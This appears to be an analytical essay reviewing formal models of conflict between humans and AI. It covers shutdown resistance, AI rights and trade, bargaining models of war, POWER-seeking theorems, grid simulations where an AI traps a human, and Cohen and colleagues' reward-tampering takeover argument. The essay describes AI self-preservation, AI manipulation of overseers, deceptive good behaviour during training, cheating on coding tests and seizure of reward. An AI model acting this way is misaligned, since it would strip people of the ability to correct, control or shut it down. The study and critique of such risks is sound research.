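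The claim that both sides will attack is less secure. It requires the AI to prefer fighting when the humans strike first, but the table lists the AI's payoff as 0 for cooperating and only "low" for fighting. If losing a fight leaves the AI with less than zero, it does better not to fight. The humans would then rather trust the AI, which gives it a reason to fight after all. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random. If resisting does not itself lower the AI's payoff but losing a fight lowers it by 10, the humans strike first with probability 0.83, which makes conflict likely but not inevitable.

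The theorem also assumes that the AI gains the same amount from resisting whatever it expects the humans to do. But that gain rises with the risk of shutdown, as the figures for p show. An AI that would cooperate with humans who trust it may therefore fight if it expects a strike. Peace depends on what each side expects as well as on the AI's goals.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a way out

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. An attack by the humans includes shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The humans' payoff is again listed first.

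| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

In this game, a party that is attacked gets 1,000 if it fights back and 0 if it doesn't, so mutual attack is a stable outcome. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects an assumption that striking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

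They attribute the payoffs to current law, which treats an AI as property. Its owner may delete it, and courts and police will support the owner. Threatening the AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein therefore ask which legal rights would change this game. A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed might make an AI obey humans who exploit it. In their example, the AI then receives 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and the humans receive 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this depends on the starting numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave the humans with less than 3,000. Such rights also require humans to give something up, so an AI would have reason to doubt that the rights would last.

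Their preferred solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a war there might be no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could gain from a surprise attack.

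This calculation ignores discounting. If each trade is worth a fixed amount, discounting limits the total value of even an endless series, so Salib and Goldstein are wrong to write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a discounted value of 3/(1 − γ), which is 300 when γ = 0.99 and 3,000 when γ = 0.999. It exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994 per trade. Parties that trade many times a day might meet this condition, since little time passes between trades.

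A more far-sighted AI has more reason to keep the peace in this model, but more reason to resist in Saklakov's. This is because Salib and Goldstein treat the gains from an attack as a lump sum. Saklakov's agent goes on earning reward after it takes control, so the more it values the future, the more it gains from taking control. If a victorious AI could use the resources it seized for ever, trade would have to be worth more than that whole stream of reward for the AI to prefer peace.

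Trade doesn't remove the bad equilibrium either. A party that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving both sides a common expectation of peace.

Humans also need something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay valuable even after AIs become better at every task. They reason that an AI would still do best to spend its time on the most valuable work and pay humans to do the rest. They limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, since a much stronger AI might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

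In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out when trade protects humans from an AI that doesn't care about them. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose humans need 30 per cent to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this share is also enough to sustain the work they do for the AI. A deal on those terms leaves the AI with 70 per cent of its maximum output. If the AI could produce at least that much without human help, it would gain nothing from the deal.

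Humans might still hold out by threatening to do damage. If the AI didn't need them at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than 30 per cent of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that both kinds of leverage weaken as AI becomes more capable.

### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational parties should usually prefer a settlement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses the bargaining model of war from political science to ask what might prevent AI and humanity from reaching one.

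Suppose that humans and an AI are competing for 100 units of resources. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Each side therefore expects 40 units from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Goldstein identifies three obstacles to such a deal.

**Information failures.** If each side believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The parties may not correct each other's mistakes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on conflict between states, notes that each side has an incentive to misrepresent its strength and resolve.

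**Power shifts.** Suppose the humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 30 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 70 to them. Next year, the AI could expect 60 from a war, so it would leave them at most 40. It could promise today to keep giving them 70, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a historical parallel, the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War.

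Human armies can limit a war by sparing cities or civilians because each side has them and expects the other to respect the limit. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and without these focal points it is harder for the two sides to agree on where to stop.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions another possible cause of conflict, a prize that the parties cannot divide. Control of an off switch might be an example, since the switch either works or doesn't. The parties could in principle hold a lottery, so some theorists trace this cause back to the inability to commit, in this case to accepting the lottery's result.

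The power-shift argument is a stronger case for pre-emption than Saklakov's theorem because it applies even if the AI has no wish to fight today. It also leads Goldstein to propose different remedies. He suggests capping increases in AI capabilities so that the terms of a settlement don't become outdated, measuring capabilities better, and giving AI systems a role in democratic institutions. Like the trade model, this analysis concerns AIs of roughly human-level power. An AI powerful enough to win a war easily would lose little that it valued by fighting.

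### Human override as a cost to many goals

These models begin with an AI whose goals conflict with people's. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the power to override an AI is a cost to it even if its goal is harmless. Let X be how far the AI would achieve its goal if nobody ever intervened, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when that happens. The AI can then expect to achieve

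X − vL.

Other things being equal, a lower v is better for any goal. In Saklakov's example with γ = 0.99, X is 100 and complying is worth 50.25, so the expected loss from human control is 49.75. The agent would give up at most 48.75 to resist, one unit less than that loss, because it also loses a step's reward by resisting.

Clark calls this claim "nearly analytic" once one adds its conditions. The goal must take time to achieve and stay the same throughout. The AI must also hold the goal as "settled", meaning it sees no corrective value in being overridden, either as evidence of what people want or as a way of catching its mistakes. The robot in the off-switch game doesn't meet this last condition, because it learns from the human's decision. Neither does an agent that is sure of its goal but expects its overseers to catch its errors.

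The argument doesn't determine what the AI will do. Clark compares four responses:

- comply and accept the loss
- become so useful that people don't want to intervene
- influence the people who decide
- remove their power to intervene.

The last of these has a drawback that Saklakov's model leaves out, because humans supply an AI's electricity, hardware and maintenance. If losing that support halved the agent's reward per step, resistance with no other penalty would be worth 49.5, slightly less than complying.

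A goal of promoting human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but Clark argues that it may not rule out manipulating the few people who hold the override. Suppose 1,000 overseers act on behalf of 8 billion people. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare and manipulation harms only the overseers, the harm falls on just one in every 8 million people it counts. The overseers would still have the override but would not want to use it. This manipulation would be hard to detect, because overseers would also rarely intervene if the AI had earned their trust.

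The conclusion depends on what the goal counts as welfare. If living under a power that nobody controls makes everyone worse off, the loss extends beyond the overseers. If the goal forbids manipulating even one person, no gain elsewhere can justify it. Clark accepts both exceptions. The argument also establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so where people rarely intervene, manipulating them may not be worth the effort. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how often real AI systems treat their goals as settled.

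### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Clark's argument requires an agent that can rank any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents that can't rank some pairs of outcomes, so that they would gain nothing by resisting shutdown.

The proposal responds to a theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can prevent somebody from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An agent that reliably leaves the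 button alone must therefore have no preference between the two outcomes.

Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, a coin-collecting agent would prefer four coins to three if shutdown comes at step 20 in both cases, but it would have no preference between shutdown at step 20 and shutdown at step 50, however many coins it would collect in each case.

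Having no preference between a short history and a long one is different from being indifferent between them. If both offer three coins, an indifferent agent would choose the long one once it offered a fourth, but an agent with no preference would still have none. In Saklakov's model, an agent with no preference between lengths would see no benefit in running for longer, and for any given length, incurring C would only leave it with less.

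### Training for neutrality

Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to behave this way on small grids. The agents collected coins and could make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The training reward, DReST, discourages an agent from repeatedly choosing games of the same length. The researchers scored the agents on two measures.

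Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one length 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same length.

Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The maximum is 1.

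Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures. But an agent can get a perfect score while collecting far fewer coins than possible. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can reach one coin in the short game and two in the long one.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always extend the game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
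| Extend it half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the long game offered 100 coins, the first policy would collect all 100 and the second would average 50.5. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and points out that they have no upper limit. People often want an agent to keep working because it can do more good that way, but a neutral agent gives this no weight. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

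The results also don't show that a neutral agent would accept shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent on this grid postpones the end of the game half the time. Thornley's proposal also requires that the agent won't give up anything to postpone shutdown, and a high Neutrality score is only indirect evidence of that. The game also has no human who wants the agent to stop and reacts if it keeps going.

Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to shut down. An agent can take a request as a sign that something is wrong, and one that cares about people's wishes may prefer to honour it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent like this might accept shutdown without being neutral about how long it runs, which would avoid the safety tax. But it would have to care what people want, and a reward like the post robot's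 gives it no reason to.

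## A human and a faster-learning AI on one small grid

An agent's goal determines whether it gains by resisting shutdown, and developers may not know what goal their training has produced. Some researchers have therefore asked which actions would be best under most possible goals. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) extended this question to two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. Even when the two had unrelated goals, positions that gave the AI more options tended to be worse for the human.

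### A measure of power

The simulations build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state s with discount factor γ, the measure is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, V(s) is the return from the best policy for R, starting in state s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

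Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of one such number, or 1/2. If the agent can stay in its current state or move permanently to one other, its POWER is the average of the larger of two such numbers, or 2/3. If it can choose among nine such states, its POWER is 0.9.

### What the theorems prove

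The theorems are about "most" reward functions, which Turner and colleagues define by taking a reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over time and must end up in one of three states: switched off, on in room A, or on in room B. The states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does better to stay on in the other four.

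According to one theorem, an action that keeps more options open than another is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The futures that follow the first action must include a copy of those that follow the second, with different states arranged in the same pattern. The agent must also have no other way to reach either group of states.

Few environments are that symmetrical. A second theorem needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. These agents tend not to end up in any one state if there are at least two others they could stay in. A switched-off agent can't leave its state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to run straight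 into a ghost, even though most of these assignments are nothing like the game's real scoring.

Both theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe its state and that it follows an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that optimality isn't essential. A similar tendency appears in many "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly meaning those that a change of goal can redirect from one set of outcomes to another.

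However, an optimal agent doesn't always move towards more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. They also say they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER tend to take it away from others.

### From random goals to trained ones

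Because developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. More than one goal can meet this condition. For instance, researchers trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the end, so its behaviour would have been optimal for either "get the coin" or "reach the end". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

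In their model, the trained agent reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, they swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other state that the agent can reach and revisit. The new goal fits the training just as well but no longer makes shutdown the best choice. If there are n such states, then among the goals that favour one choice over the other, at least n/(n + 1) favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, this is at least 90 per cent.

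A state counts towards n only if the agent is far-sighted enough for the discounted number of visits to that state to exceed 1. For a state that the agent reaches on step d and then never leaves, this number is γ^(d − 1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a state 20 steps away counts (1.35 visits), but one 30 steps away does not (0.47). With γ = 0.99, the state 30 steps away also counts (about 75 visits).

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. They also assume that the agent never experienced the shutdown state in training and can't get from the new situation to any state it visited then. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of the states the agent can now reach, so they are as arbitrary as in the original theorems. If developers include shutdowns in training, the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't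 account for an agent generalising from familiar states to similar new ones, as neural networks usually do to some extent.

### The human learns first

These theorems involve only one agent. Harris and Suo added a second and calculated both agents' POWER in three stages.

1. They drew a reward function for the human and another for the AI, then found the human's best policy while the AI moved at random.
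2. They froze the human's policy and found the AI's best response to it.
3. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged the results to get each agent's POWER in every state.

The AI represents a machine that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed. The AI has adapted to the human's policy, which was learned alongside an AI that moved at random. The human's POWER is therefore how much reward this fixed policy can still get once the AI pursues its own goal.

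The smallest environment was a 3×3 grid. Both agents moved at the same time and could share a cell, so neither could block the other. A state consisted of both agents' positions, which gave 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each reward function assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to each state.

Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these states. A correlation of 1 means that the agents' POWER rises and falls exactly in step. A negative correlation means that states with more POWER for one agent tend to have less for the other.

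### Identical goals and unrelated goals

When the two agents had identical reward functions, the correlation was necessarily 1, because both received the same reward at every step. The human did slightly better when the AI had the better position. The human's POWER was about 0.921 with the human in a corner and the AI in the centre, compared with 0.914 when they swapped places. This is presumably because the AI had learned to respond to the human's policy, while the human had planned for an AI that moved at random.

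When the reward functions were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The human now did best in the centre with the AI in a corner. The AI's POWER depended mostly on its own position and hardly on the human's, apparently because it could exploit the human's fixed policy from almost anywhere. When the AI was in the centre, it had more options and the human could expect less reward. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

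On the small grid, agents with unrelated goals conflict even though they can't get in each other's way, because the model assumes that each agent's reward depends on both positions. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. An AI with more options can do more to bring about the combinations of positions it prefers, which are usually not the ones the human wants. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been exactly zero.

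Harris and Suo also mixed the two cases. The correlation in POWER rose to zero when about 20 per cent of the pairs had identical goals and the rest had independent ones. Four fifths of the AIs in that mixture still have goals unrelated to the human's, and the result averages over both groups, so it doesn't show that an AI is harmless if it cares a little about what the human wants.

### A maze where the agents can block each other

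The larger environment was a maze of 31 cells, with 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and Suo gave the agents independent goals and tested them with and without a rule against sharing a cell. The rule reduced the number of joint states to 930. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| Agents | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
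| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, but the rule had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents care mainly about their next few moves. Under the rule, each agent loses options when the other is in the next cell, so both benefit from keeping apart, which slightly weakens the conflict between them.

Far-sighted agents can use the rule against each other. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI can trap the human there by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's especially low, when the human was in the corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the exit. The AI presumably gains because its reward depends on both agents' positions, and holding the human in place gives it more control over them.

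Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9. POWER measures what an agent could achieve from a state, averaged over its possible goals. A high value near the corridor means that the chance to trap the human is often useful, but it doesn't show that an AI with a particular goal would take it.

### What the simulations leave out

The human keeps following its frozen policy even when the AI exploits it. A human who could learn again would recover some of the lost reward. Real people could also bargain with the AI or try to switch it off. The simulated human does none of this, so the simulations can't show whether an AI would work around such resistance. They bear on the earlier question of whether an AI might gain by restricting people even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

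The AI also knows the human's policy completely when it computes its response. Any AI that had to work out people's intentions from limited evidence would make mistakes. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI moved while the human was learning. Harris and Suo used random movement throughout and suggest that other choices need systematic study.

Both agents' goals are also random, whereas real rewards are usually sparser, with many states worth nothing and a few worth a great deal. Harris and Suo acknowledge this and call their findings existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They ran hundreds of experiments and reported only a few in detail.

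A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In one comparison between short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and only 4 per cent lower, at 0.653, when the AI was at a junction, where it had more options. A correlation can therefore be strongly negative even when neither side has much to lose from the conflict.

### Useful power and catastrophic power

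The size of the effect is central to the criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

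The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but much of the support offered for that claim concerns the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

In an MDP, the first two claims are closer than they appear in this example. The reward function has to cover everything the agent values, including any scruples about robbery. If robbing the bank is still the best action under that reward function, an optimal agent will do it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely training is to produce an agent without such scruples, which the theorems can't settle by counting reward functions.

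Thorstad makes this point with an example called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If there are 9 states outside the network and 90 inside, and the agent can stay in any of them, the highest reward falls inside for 90 out of 99 shuffled reward functions, or 91 per cent. With a single shutdown state, the figure would be 10 per cent. By the logic of the theorems, designers could make most agents retire voluntarily just by adding more harmless states.

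Dreamland shows that the theorems' predictions depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, though the theorems remain true of the models they describe. A defender might sensibly answer that an agent with a goal in the outside world wouldn't care how many kinds of sheep it could count. But that answer relies on what the agent values, so it gives up the idea that the number of states alone predicts behaviour.

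Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffled versions in which the person commits a crime, but it doesn't make crime any more likely.

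Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only goals that fit the training. But their answer works only if training leaves the relevant values open, as it does when the new situation shares no states with training. The answer is much weaker for an agent trained on many situations like the new one.

Thorstad is less convincing on why training is likely to produce good enough values. Part of the evidence is a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do when reward favours something else. In the coding experiments on prohibited exploits described earlier, models kept cheating after their instructions forbade it. But cheating on a programming test is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that inferring one from the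 other requires a further argument.

### When power predicts behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim without relying on MDPs. In its model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to final outcomes, and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Suppose one option offers everything that another does and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option improves on the second in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some loss or risk to get it.

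Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. But most real decisions involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two ways to influence which of ten outcomes occurs. The first option lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected value of each option to two kinds of agent.

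| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent is satisfied by most outcomes, so it chooses the option that best protects it against the one bad outcome, while the second chooses the option with the best chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices, so predicting what an agent will do requires knowing something about its goals.

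This limitation matters less if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, so that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would then want that power, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. In a world with many strong competitors, such power may be out of reach, and Tarsney thinks the theory would then predict relatively little. Harris and Suo's AI is closer to the first case. It faces one opponent, knows that opponent's policy completely and loses only the time it spends trapping it. The results are therefore weak evidence about how an AI would behave when surrounded by people and other AIs that watch it and respond.

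Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself also takes it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Power causes conflict when people want different things and won't give way. The simulations are a small example of this, since the negative correlation appeared when the goals were independent and disappeared when they were identical.

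### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the power-seeking argument can accept that training doesn't pick goals at random. Their best reply is that training may still reinforce dangerous goals, because it can reward only behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could happen. An agent with a misaligned goal predicts that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well during training and receives a high reward, which reinforces the goal. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly.

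This would answer the example of the old lady, because an agent that would rob her only when nobody was watching would pass the same tests as an honest one. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's simulated-oversight task also behaved well only in the test. But its total reward included what it gained by exploiting the flaw when it wasn't being tested, so training favoured that policy directly. The reply instead needs an agent that already has a misaligned goal, understands its training and behaves well for that reason. The theorems about POWER don't show how often training produces such an agent.

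Carlsmith (2022) makes a more limited claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default, because power is useful for so many of those objectives. But Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that developers could, without much difficulty if they tried, train such systems not to seek power in unintended ways across a wide enough range of situations.

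The defenders don't need to show that most AIs would seek power. As Tarsney notes, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to do so is more than enough to worry about. A much lower probability could also justify precautions if the harm were permanent. But estimating that probability requires evidence about how real systems learn their goals, because it can't be determined by counting possible reward functions.

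## An agent that protects its reward from human interference

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its own reward and defend it against anyone who might interfere. The paper traces this conflict with people to how the agent learns its goal. When people give an agent a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

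### The box and the camera

Their main example, which Cohen and Hutter retold for general readers in The Conversation, begins with a magic box that displays a correct measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. Because the box is always correct, any problem that arises can't be due to a flawed measure of what people want.

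The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, because nobody can give it a complete model of the real world. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts asked why designers don't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that there is no clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Developers now give language models written instructions, but they still train those models with rewards that some physical system has to compute and deliver.

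After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Either its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the data leave their relative odds unchanged. An agent that began by giving the camera hypothesis a 10 per cent chance will still give it 10 per cent after a million steps.

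To tell the two hypotheses apart, the agent has to make the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box. It could write "1" on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the lens while the box shows 0.6. It would then receive a reward of 1, which would refute the box hypothesis. The test could not have favoured that hypothesis, because the reward comes from the camera.

Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work keeps the box at 0.6 and that the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability p. If the box hypothesis is right, the test wastes one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can leave the paper in place and earn 1 instead of 0.6 from then on. The expected gain from testing is

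p × 0.4/(1 − γ) − (1 − p) × 0.6.

This is positive if p is above about 1.5 per cent when γ = 0.99, or above 13 per cent when γ = 0.9.

Once the paper is in place, the agent receives the highest possible reward, and its only remaining goal is to keep it. Asteroids or cosmic rays might damage the camera, but people are a more immediate threat because they would want to take the paper away. As in Saklakov's model of shutdown, a 1 per cent risk per step of losing everything would halve the return of an agent with γ = 0.99. More energy can always reduce the remaining risk a little, so Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, which would leave people with none to live on if it won.

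*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of interference "reward tampering". An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the reward, or with the function's input, as in the example of the paper over the lens. In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, the agent exploits a flawed reward without tampering with the process that delivers it.

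### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen repeats and defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first four imply that the agent will tamper with its reward, and the last two imply a conflict that people lose.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will do "at least human-level hypothesis generation" about an unknown environment. It will therefore think of the camera hypothesis.
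2. An advanced agent that faces uncertainty "is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning" and to act on this rationally. It will therefore run a test that is worth its cost.
3. The agent is "not likely to have a large inductive bias" against the camera hypothesis in favour of the box hypothesis. An inductive bias is a preference for some explanations before any data come in, and a strong enough one would stop the agent from taking the camera hypothesis seriously.
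4. The cost of an experiment to separate the two hypotheses "is small according to both", and such experiments are possible.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, "it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space". This provides a route to lasting control of the reward.
6. An agent that is advanced enough "is likely to be able to beat a suboptimal agent in a game", provided that the game can be won. This gets the agent past the people in its way.

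The third assumption fails for some agents. If an agent has only ever seen chess boards, "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler explanation of its rewards than "the world is a planet with a computer that stores the results of chess games". Cohen accepts this, but expects agents that do economically useful work to have a model of the real world already, so the idea that their reward has a physical source would not be far-fetched.

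### Beating a suboptimal opponent

The adversarial step depends on the sixth assumption. Under the first five alone, the agent would have an incentive to control its reward, and some sequence of actions would give it that control, but people might still stop it. A "suboptimal" opponent is any that plays less than perfectly, which includes every human institution.

Cohen defends this assumption mostly by definition. The assumption amounts to the claim that an AI capable of taking over the world is a coherent idea, and an agent that would lose to people doesn't count as "sufficiently advanced". Cohen makes no claim about "merely Einstein-level agents" and doesn't say when stronger ones will exist. Defining the agent this way makes the assumption hard to deny, but it shifts the disagreement to whether anyone will build such an agent.

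The assumption is less secure as a prediction about a particular system. A generally strong agent can still lose some games, and strong game-playing programs have lost to much weaker opponents that found a flaw in their play. People also act first, because they decide what the agent can access and when to use the agent.

An agent that would probably win a fight with people may still do better to leave them alone. As with resistance to shutdown, it has to weigh the risk of a failed attack against the risk that people will interfere later. If people hardly threaten its reward, it has little reason to attack unless it is almost certain to win. Suppose it already receives the maximum reward, would lose all future reward if an attack failed, and otherwise faces a one-in-a-million chance per step that people will take the reward away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it should attack only if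 its chance of winning is above 99.99 per cent.

Cohen's account partly answers this point. The agent would hide its plan until people could no longer stop it, so there might never be an open fight with an uncertain result. But it would have to gain a great deal of power without anybody noticing, and being discovered would carry the same risk as a failed attack.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

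The main objection concerns an earlier step. Turner, first author of the paper that introduced the POWER theorems, argues that training uses reward to change an agent, but the agent need not come to want reward. Each delivery the post robot makes reinforces whatever computations led to it, such as recognising doors and heading for the post room. If the robot never thought about its reward along the way, training has no such thoughts to reinforce. If it later discovers that a computer in the basement stores its reward, it may have no inclination to go there. It might even stay away, because reinforcing itself for visiting the basement would lead it to make fewer deliveries. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet animals don't make this their aim.

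In the essay, Cohen concedes that an agent could collect a lot of reward at chess just by trying to win. But suppose people keep putting an agent into unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. At first it doesn't know what counts as success, so to play well it has to test ideas about where reward comes from. An agent that does well in a wide range of environments must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen then argues that such an agent would at least consider pursuing reward this way elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

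Cohen also argues that people are a poor guide to how reinforcement-learning agents would behave. Most people don't devote their lives to triggering dopamine, but they have innate drives as well as goals learned by reinforcement. Many remember, for example, being attracted to others before they had any experience that could have rewarded the attraction.

Turner's case is strongest for an agent that learns by policy gradients, stops learning before deployment, and never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training. Cohen's is strongest for an agent that chooses plans by predicting its future reward, or one that keeps learning from reward while it works, because these agents pursue reward by design. Cohen's reply is weak where it infers that an agent able to pursue reward will pursue it everywhere. A player in a new game watches the score to learn what the game is about, but this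 doesn't give the player a reason to prefer editing the scoreboard to playing.

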